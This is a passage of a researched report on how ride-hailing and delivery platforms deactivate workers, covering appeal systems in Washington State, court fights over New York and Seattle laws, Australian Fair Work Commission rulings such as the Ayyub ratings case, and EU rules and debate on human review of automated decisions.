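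Even if only 2% of drivers lost their accounts every six months, a driver who worked for five years would have an 18% chance of losing hers. The true risk may be lower, since Uber said "fewer than" 2%, and it may be higher for new drivers than for experienced ones.

Uber's figure also excludes temporary blocks. The Seattle drivers who returned after a median of 111 days might not appear in a count of permanent deactivations, although many lost months of income.

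Delivery companies report broadly similar deactivation rates. Instacart says it deactivated about 5% of its workers in the past year, which would be around 600 of its 12,000 in New York (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*). Amazon puts its rate at 2.9% of about 73,400 people who deliver packages in their own cars, or about 2,100. These figures don't show which company treats workers best, because a company with a low rate might be slow to act on fraud or dangerous driving.

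### An appeal in Washington State

Washington State replaced Seattle's system for ride-hailing drivers with a statewide one in 2023. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the new system works, based on discussions with Drivers Union staff and the text of the law.

1. The company notifies the driver when it blocks the account. According to Washington State L&I, the notice must mention the possible right to an appeal and give contact details for the state's Driver Resource Center, as well as the reason for the block.
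2. Drivers Union, which runs the centre under a state contract, interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's first language. It collects messages, earnings records and other evidence.
3. The driver signs forms allowing the union to represent them. The union's legal staff then ask the company why it blocked the account.
4. The union and the company try to reach a settlement. Most cases end here.
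5. If they can't agree, the case goes to a panel that includes a neutral member acceptable to both sides. The panel applies a just-cause standard, which requires a fair reason for the deactivation, and must meet deadlines.
6. The panel can make a binding decision and award back pay.

The process addresses several weaknesses of an internal review. Drivers learn who can represent them as soon as they lose their income, and someone outside the company takes part in the decision. A dedicated fund and Seattle's labour office help pay for the centre. An appeal would be much less useful to drivers who had just lost their earnings if they had to fund it themselves.

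State law leaves the formula for back pay to the companies and the union. The union divides the driver's earnings over the 12 weeks before the block by 84 to get a daily average, then multiplies that by the number of days without access. For a driver who earned $12,600 in those 12 weeks, the average is $150 a day, so the formula would give her $16,650 before interest for a block of 111 days. If she had been ill for half of the 12 weeks, it would give her about half of what she would normally have earned.

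Between the Seattle centre's opening and late 2024, the union helped reactivate more than 1,400 drivers and won about $3.5 million for drivers, an average of about $2,500 per reactivated driver. Seattle's rules set a default of $200 a day when the company neither supplies earnings records nor accepts the driver's. At that rate, $2,500 covers less than two weeks, and a 111-day block would come to $22,200.

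Some drivers, such as those whose licences really had expired, were owed nothing. Others may have accepted a small payment to get back to work sooner. But if wrongly blocked drivers typically recover only a tenth of their losses, back pay gives companies little incentive to avoid mistakes.

The union's total also makes it unclear which cases the 80% covers. If 80% of all 1,420 Seattle cases had ended in reinstatement, about 1,140 drivers would have returned by January 2023, leaving only about 260 of the union's total for nearly two years under the state system. Far fewer drivers may have won under the new rules. But the 80% may also apply to a smaller group, since Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe it as the rate for drivers who "qualified for representation". Elsewhere they write that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations "upon appeal", which would wrongly include drivers who appealed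 without the union.

### The work behind a back-pay claim

Calculating back pay took union staff hours per case. They photographed 12 weeks of earnings statements on the driver's phone, typed the numbers into a spreadsheet and used another tool to work out the interest. Staff sometimes confused one year's figures with another's, and a missing week could require a second appointment. Some drivers couldn't open their earnings records because the company had locked them out of the app.

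Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built FareShare to automate reports for arbitration over driver deactivations. Drivers link their Uber or Lyft accounts, and the software copies their trip and earnings data. A member of the legal team then enters the deactivation date to generate the report.

| Task | By hand | With FareShare |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting earnings history | 25 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Preparing the report | 2–3 hours | 2 minutes |

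During a three-month trial, 178 drivers signed up. If each had needed a report, the tool would have saved about 420 to 600 hours of work. The union could also use the data to check what the companies told it. But transferring the records could take up to a day, and security warnings from the platforms frightened some drivers. Many were already wary of giving outside software access to their accounts because they feared retaliation.

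FareShare doesn't shorten the interviews or negotiations, so it reduces only part of the work of an appeal. The trial is more useful as evidence of how hard it would be for a driver to prepare a claim alone. The companies already have exact earnings records, so a law requiring them to attach a 12-week earnings statement to every deactivation notice could eliminate most of that preparation.

Seattle's default of $200 a day gave companies some reason to supply the records, but only for drivers who earned less than that. If a driver averaged $260 a day, a company could pay her $60 a day less by withholding her records and refusing to accept her own evidence.

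### When a dangerous driver returns

Reinstating a dangerous driver can do far more harm than delaying an innocent driver's return, because a passenger travels alone with a stranger who controls the car and may learn where she lives. Uber and Lyft argued in their lawsuits that New York City's law would keep unsafe drivers on the road, including some accused of sexual misconduct (Wiessner, 2026, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law*).

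The threshold formula W/(W + M), which compares the harm of a wrongful penalty (W) with that of a missed violation (M), supports this objection. If leaving a dangerous driver on the road does nine times as much harm as removing an innocent one, the company should act once there is a 10% chance that the accusation is true. Under a "more likely than not" standard, it could not act until the chance exceeded 50%. Assault accusations often depend on one person's word, so a company might never meet that standard even when the passenger is telling the truth.

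A panel that looks only at the latest complaint could also miss a pattern. Suppose three passengers independently accuse the same driver, and each accusation has a 40% chance of being true. Each is more likely false than true, but the chance that at least one is true is 78%. This would overstate the risk if the complaints shared a cause other than the driver's conduct, such as prejudice, but the panel would need to see all three to judge whether they did.

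Lawmakers have responded by exempting serious misconduct. New York's law lets companies dismiss drivers for fraud, account sharing and "egregious misconduct", which includes violence, sexual harassment or assault, and discrimination, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Sues New York City Over ‘Reckless’ Driver Protection Law* (2026). Companies don't have to give the 14 days' notice for egregious misconduct, so their objection is weaker for the most serious accusations than their public statements suggest.

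According to Wiessner, companies might have to reinstate drivers deactivated since 2019 solely because those drivers had not received the required notice. A driver could then return without anyone deciding that she was innocent or safe. After several years, the passenger or other evidence might also be hard to find.

Washington State goes further than New York's notice exemption by excluding some deactivations from its appeal system. Besides the fraud exclusion, a driver cannot appeal a deactivation related to an allegation of discrimination, harassment, or physical or sexual assault. This protects passengers from a mistaken reinstatement, but a driver falsely accused of assault gets no independent hearing. If Abdella's passengers had accused him of assault, he could not have used the state process, even after the police found he was not at fault.

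The state treats accusations of drink- or drug-driving differently. A driver can't appeal while the company is investigating, but the investigation must finish within 10 business days. This protects passengers immediately without making the accusation final. The same approach could work for other serious accusations, with a longer limit where the police are involved. Paying drivers who turn out to be innocent would reduce the harm of a wrongful suspension and make it easier to justify suspending people on weak evidence. Permanent removal could then require stronger evidence.

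Evidence is missing on what reinstated drivers do afterwards. Companies could compare their later rates of crashes and serious complaints with those of similarly experienced drivers who have never lost an account. If the reinstated drivers had much worse records, the panels would need to be stricter. If there were little difference, the safety objection would be much weaker, at least for the kinds of cases that drivers can currently appeal.

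### Keeping the reason secret

Companies also object to explaining deactivations. In its complaint against New York's law for delivery workers, Uber argues that details about fraud cases would help couriers avoid detection. Uber and Instacart are also concerned that workers could identify the customers who reported them.

The fraud argument is a reasonable one for withholding the exact rules a detector uses, but an innocent worker needs to know what she appears to have done. Gregory Hardin, a driver interviewed by Walk-Morris, said Uber flagged his account for a login from another device, then closed it two weeks after he bought a new iPhone. If that is accurate, a receipt for the phone might have resolved the matter, but a driver told only that he had committed fraud wouldn't know to provide one.

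### Courts and new laws in 2026

American courts have reached different results on deactivation laws, partly because the companies have used different constitutional arguments.

In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block Seattle's deactivation ordinance, which covers delivery and other app-based workers but not ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Instacart argued that the ordinance violated their freedom of speech by making them write down their deactivation policies and limiting what those policies could say. The court held in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026) that the ordinance regulates the closing of accounts, which is conduct rather than speech. It added that the ordinance would probably survive even if it did regulate speech, because the speech would be commercial and therefore less protected.

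Judge Bennett, one of the three judges, disagreed in part. He thought the ordinance did compel speech and that the companies had raised serious questions, so he would have sent the case back to the lower court.

The ordinance's definition of egregious misconduct covers conduct that endangers someone's safety, deliberately causes economic harm, or is threatening, harassing or abusive. It also covers failing to keep a valid driving licence. Ordinary traffic violations and collisions count only if a worker has had more than three violations or at-fault collisions in three years. A company can therefore act quickly against someone with a bad driving record, but not over an isolated minor crash.

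New York's city council passed Local Law 52 in January 2026, overriding a mayoral veto. The law would require ride-hailing companies to show just cause or a genuine economic reason for removing a driver, and would let thousands of people deactivated since 2019 seek reinstatement, Quartz (2026) reports. On 21 July, a week before the law was due to take effect, Judge Gregory Woods temporarily blocked the city from enforcing it.

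Woods relied on the constitutional protection of contracts, which the Ninth Circuit had not considered. He found that the law probably "substantially impairs" the companies' contracts with drivers, according to *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (Mealey's, 2026). A law that does this needs a broad public purpose, but he thought this one protected only "a narrow class of drivers".

Regulating deactivation can also help drivers who never lose their accounts, by making them less afraid to cancel an unsafe ride or report a passenger. The argument that deactivation is too rare to regulate leaves out this benefit. Among the Texas gig workers Human Rights Watch surveyed, more feared deactivation than had experienced it.

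The injunction is not a final ruling. Unions and workers' rights groups have asked the federal appeals court for New York to lift it, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. In early November the law was still blocked.

The companies are now trying to stop New York's separate law for delivery workers. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and would require notice, a stated reason, milder discipline before deactivation and an independent appeal. Lebowitz reports that Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October 2026, arguing that the law interferes with their judgement about whom to allow on their apps. Amazon has cited the ruling on Local Law 52 in support. Supporters of the law also cite safety, arguing that couriers who fear deactivation ride more dangerously.

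In August 2026, Illinois passed a law that lets ride-hailing drivers unionise and prepares for a new appeals process. That process could eventually show whether outside help with appeals changes Chicago's low reinstatement rate. The city would need to count the same kinds of removals before and after the change, and to separate drivers who had renewed a document from those the company had wrongly penalised.

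Colorado's 2024 law could help with counting deactivations and reversals. It requires companies to report deactivations periodically and disclose their appeals procedures, and it provides for an organisation to represent drivers. To be useful, the reports should give the number of deactivations by reason and length, how many drivers appealed, and how many won because the company had made a mistake. The state could then calculate what share of all deactivations, and what share of appeals, ended in a reversal.

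## What Australian tribunal cases show about deactivation

Australian tribunal cases provide some detail about how companies decide to remove workers from their apps. American reinstatement rates, which measure how many drivers returned to an app, reveal little about this. Since February 2025, gig workers in Australia have been able to challenge a deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. Both sides give evidence, companies may have to hand over documents, and the Commission publishes its reasons.

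### Who can bring a claim

The law protects "employee-like" workers, who are contractors in a position similar to an employee's. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), they must have at least two characteristics from a list that includes low bargaining power, little authority over the work, and pay no higher than a comparable employee's. They must also have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months. They have 21 days after a deactivation takes effect to apply, unless there are exceptional circumstances.

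"Regularly" means an average of 60 hours a month or work on three days a week, according to FairWork Mate's *[2025] FWC 2370* (2025), a case summary from a legal information service. In that case, Uber's trip logs showed fewer hours than the driver's records, which included time waiting for trips. Another driver, Dugan, had worked regularly for about three months in 2024 and ten weeks in 2025. HRD's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver's unfair deactivation claim* reports that the Commission refused to add the two periods together, so he had no protection.

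People who first try to settle the matter with the company can miss the 21-day limit. FairWork Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) describes an Uber Eats driver who applied 64 days late. He cited a family loss, poor mental health, financial hardship and his attempts to resolve the deactivation with Uber, but the Commission rejected his claim. In Seattle, by contrast, workers must appeal to the company before they can complain to the city.

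To count as a digital labour platform, software must also allocate the work. A transcription business used an online portal, but its staff chose who got each job. The Commission therefore found that the portal did not qualify and dismissed a transcriber's claim, according to Business Chamber Queensland's *The human touch* (2026). Because the test concerns only how people get work, a business that assigned jobs by hand but used software to close accounts could fall outside the law. A business that used software to assign jobs would be covered even if its staff closed accounts by hand.

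### The Deactivation Code and the remedies

Under the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, a company normally has to warn the worker, send a preliminary deactivation notice, consider the reply, and then announce its final decision as soon as reasonably practicable. To decide whether a deactivation was unfair, the Commission must consider whether the company had a valid reason related to the worker's capacity or conduct, whether it followed the Code, and anything else the Commission finds relevant.

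The law treats serious misconduct separately, and the Fair Work Commission decides whether it happened. In *Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a complaint accused a driver of sexually inappropriate behaviour, and Uber argued that the Code therefore did not apply. The Commission found that Uber had not established serious misconduct, applied the Code, and ordered Uber to reactivate him. In Washington State, an accusation of harassment or sexual assault would have prevented an appeal.

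The Commission can order a company to reactivate a worker and restore lost pay. It cannot award other compensation or make Uber remove a bad review, HR Leader reports. Employees who win unfair dismissal cases usually get money instead of their jobs back. From October to December 2025, the Commission found 33 dismissals unfair and ordered reinstatement in 6 cases and compensation in 24, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*. If the Commission thinks a deactivated driver was treated unfairly but might be dangerous, it cannot compensate him instead of reactivating him.

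### Reactivating a driver during the case

Mohammad Hotak had driven for Uber for more than four years when he picked up three passengers in Adelaide one night in March 2025. He reported that they assaulted him after he told them to stop using drugs in his car. The rider reported that Hotak had threatened them with a baseball bat. Hotak denied having a weapon. He had called the emergency number immediately and made a police report. Uber deactivated him on 8 April.

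Uber restored Hotak's account on 19 May, just before it filed its response to his claim in the Fair Work Commission. It accepted that it could not show the deactivation was fair, but argued that the Commission could no longer order a remedy because he was already driving again. That would have left him without pay for the 41 days he had lost, since the Commission can order lost pay only if it also orders reactivation, as it noted in a later case.

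A Full Bench, a panel of three Commission members, rejected Uber's argument and made both orders. It reasoned that Uber could otherwise reactivate workers at any time during a case and "deny meaningful redress for unfair deactivation". The Transport Workers' Union, which represented Hotak, quotes this passage in *Fair Work Commission orders lost pay in landmark victory* (2025).

The ruling makes a wrongful deactivation more expensive for the company, but only if the driver applies to the Commission.

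Uber Eats has continued to reactivate workers during proceedings. It restored Tanzeel Ur Rehman's account in February 2026, about seven weeks after he applied, and did not contest that the deactivation was unfair. Rehman carried on with his claim for lost pay.

### The case of Umair Ayyub

The clearest published example of a metric-based penalty is the case of Umair Ayyub, an Uber Eats driver in Canberra. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes how he lost his account after more than 18,000 trips as a passenger driver and then 5,856 deliveries, with no recorded complaint about a defective order.

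1. In late 2024, Uber Eats introduced a minimum satisfaction rating of 85%. It told Ayyub on 21 February 2025, but also counted ratings from before that date.
2. Software compared his ratings with the threshold and sent him warnings, followed by a preliminary deactivation notice. No person took part in any decision up to that point.
3. A review team in the Philippines or India assessed his reply. The team could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include his explanations about parking, traffic and deliveries to apartment buildings.
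4. Uber Eats decided to deactivate him on 3 June, but did not send the final notice until 8 July.

Ayyub's rating came from customers and merchants, who could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of his last 100 ratings before the preliminary notice, 20 were negative, and nine of those had no explanation. One merchant's reason was "no delivery bag", although Ayyub gave unchallenged evidence that he always used one.

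Only 7.2% of deliveries received any rating. At that rate, 100 ratings represent about 1,400 deliveries, so his 20 negative ratings came from about 1.4% of his work. Unhappy customers may also be more likely to respond. For example, a driver might make 1,000 deliveries and satisfy 980 customers (98%). If 61 of the satisfied customers and 11 of the 20 unhappy ones leave a rating, 7.2% of deliveries have a rating, and the driver scores 84.7% and fails the test.

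Uber Eats used a running total but also required drivers to score 85% across their last ten rated trips, and it never told them about this method. Ten ratings are too few to judge anyone fairly. Two thumbs-down would put a driver at 80%, and a driver with a long-run rating of 92% would get at least two in ten ratings about 19% of the time.

The running total, by contrast, responded too slowly. After his final warning, Ayyub's new ratings averaged 85.7%, but older ones kept his total below 85%. A driver who had 32 positive ratings out of 40 at his final warning and then improved to 85.7% would need another 280 ratings to bring the total up to 85%. That would take about 3,900 deliveries, so such a modest improvement could not save his account in time.

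On 10 April 2026, a Full Bench ruled that the deactivation was unfair and ordered Uber Eats to reactivate Ayyub. It also found an order for lost pay appropriate and told the two sides to discuss the amount. The bench considered the threshold unreasonable as Uber Eats had applied it to him. It held that the Code requires the company to weigh the relevant considerations, "a judgment which would need to be made by a human actor". It found two further breaches: the five-week delay, and warnings that did not tell Ayyub he could get help from a union delegate or employee. The bench described the approach as "illogical and arbitrary" (quoted in Ittimani, 2026, *Uber driver Michael was assaulted by passengers*).

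People reviewed this case, although HRD's headline calls it an "automated dismissal". Their instructions prevented them from considering his explanations, so more careful reviewers could not have considered them either. This problem differs from automation bias, and training reviewers to question the software would not fix it.

The ruling also doesn't prohibit rating thresholds. A platform could still deactivate a worker for poor ratings if it disclosed the standard and the calculation beforehand and gave a human reviewer real authority to consider the worker's reply. Seattle goes further by prohibiting deactivations based only on an aggregate rating. The bench didn't have to decide whether each unhappy customer was mistaken, because a deactivation can be procedurally unfair even if some of the complaints behind it are true.

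### Earlier rulings and legal representation

Deputy President Dean of the Commission had ruled against Ayyub in January 2026, and two earlier decisions had found the 85% threshold reasonable. The workers in those cases represented themselves. Ayyub had the union and a barrister, which allowed the Full Bench to examine questions nobody had raised before, according to HRD.

Representation probably mattered because the faults in the calculation were hard to see from outside the company. A driver knows when a customer has been rude, but he is unlikely to know that the company combines a running total with a ten-trip test. A lawyer can ask the company how it produced the score and question the person who answers.

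*Launceston Uber Eats driver with low ratings loses bid to be reinstated*, from Pulse Tasmania, reports on Waqar Ahmad Dar, whose ratings stayed between 64% and 76% for several months while other drivers in Launceston averaged 92%. Those drivers presumably had the same kinds of customers, so the gap can't easily be explained by unhappy customers being more likely to leave ratings. Dar also admitted that he sometimes left food at the wrong place, partly because it was dark and he was unsure of addresses.

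The Commission found that Uber had warned Dar twice, offered him training and followed the Code. It also heard that a person had reviewed his case. Commissioner Leyla Yilmaz accepted that failing to meet the minimum rating was a valid reason for deactivation. A representative might still have helped Dar, who expected a phone call after replying to the preliminary notice but never asked for one, and who did not tell Uber that he had anxiety.

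As with the Seattle drivers, comparing Ayyub with drivers who had no union behind them doesn't measure how much representation helps.

### Complaints from passengers

Cases based on complaints are harder to decide, because the tribunal has to weigh a driver's word against that of passengers who usually don't appear. In one case, three passengers complained within four months that a driver was speeding while using his phone. Uber's records had him driving at 93 km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone, according to *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026). The driver denied the allegations and pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips.

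Commissioner Stephen Crawford ordered Uber to reinstate the driver. Crawford thought the passengers might have complained because they disliked the driver, and found that Uber had supplied too little raw data to support its speed figures. Uber had also given the driver too little detail about the complaints for him to respond properly.

Uber appealed, arguing that Crawford had ignored the danger of identifying passengers and understated the risk of putting the driver back on the road. Accounts of the hearing also seem to conflict. According to So, the driver's evidence held up under cross-examination, but Uber says Crawford decided the matter on paper without hearing live evidence.

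If Uber's figures were correct, the ruling reinstated a driver who had gone 49 km/h over the speed limit. But those figures could have been checked against raw location data without any passenger having to testify. Uber's objection that complainants need protection is much weaker for such data than in cases that depend entirely on what someone said or did inside a car.

Drivers have also won because Uber mishandled the procedure. The Fair Work Commission found breaches of the Code and ordered reactivation in *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), which concerned alleged sexual misconduct, and in *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025). Another reinstated driver, whom So mentions, had faced 16 misconduct claims, including causing a crash and making sexualised comments. Such a record makes Uber's concern easier to understand, although complaints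 alone do not establish what happened.

The problem extends beyond Uber. In *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), a driver who delivered packages through the Amazon Flex app won reactivation and compensation for lost earnings at the Fair Work Commission.

Uber has also won cases over rider complaints. It deactivated one driver, Anwar, after four riders accused him of rude and aggressive behaviour, including suggestive remarks to two young women. FairWork Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) reports that the Commission found Uber had followed the Code and considered his responses. A Full Bench refused him permission to appeal, and in November 2026 the Federal Court dismissed his challenge to that refusal, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026).

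According to FairWork Mate, the Commission also upheld the deactivation, over reports of substance abuse, of a driver who had completed more than 16,000 trips. It dismissed a claim from a driver whom two riders had accused of seeking payment outside the app. Uber also won a case involving three complaints about a man's driving, the same number as in the case it lost before Crawford, so the number of complaints doesn't determine the result.

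### How typical the published cases are

Ittimani reports that dozens of drivers had brought claims by April 2026, when Uber had tens of thousands of drivers in Australia. The Commission's quarterly figures have no separate line for deactivations, so they don't show how many claims drivers filed, settled or won.

According to the Commission's figures, 4,030 ordinary unfair dismissal cases ended without a ruling in the last three months of 2025. The Commission found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair. If deactivation claims follow a similar pattern, the published decisions don't show how most drivers' claims ended, and they also leave out drivers who never applied.

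The cases that reach a ruling are also unusual. A company may settle when it expects to lose, and a worker may give up when the case looks hopeless. A company may also fight a weak case to defend a policy it applies to everyone. The share of rulings that workers win would therefore be a poor estimate of the share of deactivations that are wrongful, even if it counted every published decision.

A single case can still be good evidence about procedure. The five prescribed matters were part of the review process, not one employee's mistake, so other drivers whose ratings cases went through the same process would have faced the same limit. An Uber spokesperson told Ittimani that the company never makes these decisions lightly. The Ayyub ruling shows what Uber's review of a low rating involved, which readers can't learn from a general statement like that one or from a reinstatement rate.

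It is less clear how far the rulings have changed Uber's practice. TWU (2026) says that platforms such as Uber now deactivate fewer people and use more "human led processes", but it gives no figures and uses the claim to recruit members. Uber could test the claim by publishing its monthly deactivations for low ratings before and after April 2026. It could also review the accounts that it closed by the method the Full Bench rejected. Otherwise, a driver who lost his account in the same way as Ayyub but missed the 21-day deadline may gain nothing from the ruling.

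### AI-written claims and the capacity to hear appeals

The Fair Work Commission is struggling with its caseload. It received 44,039 applications of all kinds in the ten months to the end of April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous financial year, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). The monthly rate was about 20% higher than in that year. The Commission expected its workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years, and its general manager, Murray Furlong, called the situation "unsustainable".

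Generative AI is one of several causes. Early results from research for the Commission indicate that a significant proportion of applicants use it. Furlong also points to budget constraints, several major cases, and a court ruling that required the Commission to decide about 1,400 extra disputes over its jurisdiction. More people also represent themselves now, and they need more help from staff. If there are only dozens of deactivation claims, they add little to the total, but gig workers depend on the same tribunal.

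Anwar's case shows how AI can prolong a weak claim. He told the Federal Court that he had used a large language model to prepare his submissions. He argued that the Full Bench had worked from a file missing documents that Uber had been compelled to produce. The court explained that such documents do not automatically become evidence and attributed his misunderstanding to the model. It ordered him to pay costs because he had started the case without reasonable cause.

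The court was also concerned that Anwar might be a vexatious litigant, someone who repeatedly brings groundless cases. But it noted that he had only one dispute and that his use of the model may have prolonged his mistaken arguments. A costs order that results from trusting a chatbot is a heavy burden for a driver who has already lost his income.

AI could also help people with good claims. A driver who doesn't know about the 21-day limit or the Code could use a model to learn about both in a minute, and might also learn to ask how the company calculated his rating. Many workers have no union to tell them this. More capable models should make fewer legal mistakes, but they will also make it even easier to apply.

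Suppose a tribunal can finish 100 cases a month and receives 90, of which 45 are strong. AI then raises the number of applications to 150, of which 60 are strong. Fifteen more people a month bring a strong claim, but the backlog grows by 50 cases a month. After a year, a new applicant waits an extra six months.

That delay would add to waits that are already long. Khan waited about five and a half months for a decision after Uber Eats removed him, and Ayyub waited nine months for his successful appeal.

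The Commission is trying to sort cases sooner. In one pilot for employees' disputes, staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days and try to settle the dispute informally, often before the employer has filed a response. Early results suggest that this can finish many cases quickly. The same approach could work well for deactivations that a document or police report can resolve, but it would work less well for a case like Ayyub's, where the fault was in the company's method. A quick private settlement might have restored his account but left the five-matter review in place for everyone else.

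## Whether human review catches wrong penalties

In Umair Ayyub's case, the Australian tribunal held that a human must weigh the facts before a platform closes a worker's account. European law and many laws on government software rely on the same safeguard. Human review works only if reviewers notice the software's mistakes and can act on them.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. The law allows exceptions, for example when someone has given explicit consent, but the organisation must then protect the person, such as by offering a human review.

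If a rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could avoid it by paying someone to click "approve" on everything. To prevent this, European data protection authorities have issued guidance that human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023).

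The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), better known as the Platform Work Directive, is stricter and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, including temporary blocks. An app could not suspend a courier at midnight and have an employee review the case in the morning. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks.

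The directive also requires that people who oversee automated decisions have the training and authority to override them, and it bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. But it does not expressly extend this protection to every employee who approves a suspension. If a platform gave oversight to a small compliance team and had an outsourced call centre approve suspensions, the protection might cover only the compliance team.

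Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline, and found that about half of the other countries were debating bills. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, listed with those three by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Germany did not even have a draft in the autumn, when its upper house was still asking the government for one, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*.

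The GDPR applies directly in every member state, but a directive generally depends on national legislation. So for now, most platform workers in Europe have to rely on Article 22 and on how courts interpret the word "solely" in it.

### What Uber's reviewers did

Four Uber drivers went to the Dutch courts over the meaning of that word after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Their instructions required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

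In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's review of drivers' cases by two employees was "meaningful human intervention", partly because both had to agree, according to the law firm De Clercq. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023. TaxiPoint reports that the court found the reviewers had worked remotely from Krakow and had not heard the drivers' side, and that Uber had not made clear what qualifications they had. The court concluded that their involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

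That finding covered three of the four drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth before closing the account, and the court accepted this as plausible evidence that a person had really been involved.

The court found that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions. The ruling does not establish that the reviewers approved everything the software sent them, or that the three drivers were innocent. A company with a good review process could lose for the same reason if it kept no record of what its reviewers did.

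The drivers had also asked Uber to explain its decisions. The court read the GDPR's right to an explanation as covering only solely automated decisions, so the three drivers whose review was symbolic won this claim too, while the fourth, who got an interview, lost it. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can be decisive even when a person takes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. The Platform Work Directive would remove this limit for platform workers, because it also requires reasons for decisions that software merely supports.

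The court ruled the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company. Drivers wanted information about the fraud probability score and "earning profile" that Ola assigned to them, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. In the Uber and Ola cases together, the court granted most of the requests and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. ADCU, the drivers' union, reported that the lower court had classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as an automated decision in 2021. The Ola case provides more evidence about what drivers can find out than about what reviewers did.

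According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling against it, and the company faced a penalty of €584,000.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or when it blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings.

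Uber will appeal the fine. It says its policies include human review, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company also says the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation, according to a news extract from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022, so it doesn't show how Uber works now. It also doesn't show how many of the blocked drivers had done nothing wrong.

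### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that adding a human reviewer to every decision would protect anyone, though it would satisfy much of the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen rely on human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely.

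Green's main objection is that people are bad at reviewing automated decisions. Automation bias leads them to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the software didn't flag them (errors of omission). Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

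Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and telling people to check the software's output does not eliminate it either. Explaining the output sometimes makes people trust it more, even when it is wrong. Green thinks the task itself is the problem. An organisation buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to recognise its mistakes.

His second objection is that a reviewer can take the blame for a bad system. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers may have been careless, but the chief's department chose to use such unreliable software.

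Green would make agencies publish a written case for any algorithm they want to use in important decisions, including evidence that the planned human review works. They could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the case. Under such a rule, an agency with a process like Uber's would have to test whether two remote reviewers caught mistakes before anyone lost an account.

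Reviewing penalties is easier than Green's argument suggests. Much of Green's evidence about harmful overrides comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, while penalties usually concern something that has already happened. A reviewer who phones Ana can learn that she lent her phone to her sister, so he can correct the software's mistake without being better than it at analysing logins.

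But it may also make people more likely to trust the software. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as reading cockpit instruments. When people make predictions, they more often ignore good advice.

### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues also provide the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors. They studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, screeners saw a risk score of 1 to 20 based on the family's records. The software labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a screener who wanted to dismiss one needed a supervisor's approval.

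The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some scores, often by reading parts of a family's history as zero. Using data on 11,802 referrals, the researchers could recalculate the scores and compare how screeners treated correct and incorrect ones. Introducing such errors deliberately for an experiment would have been unethical.

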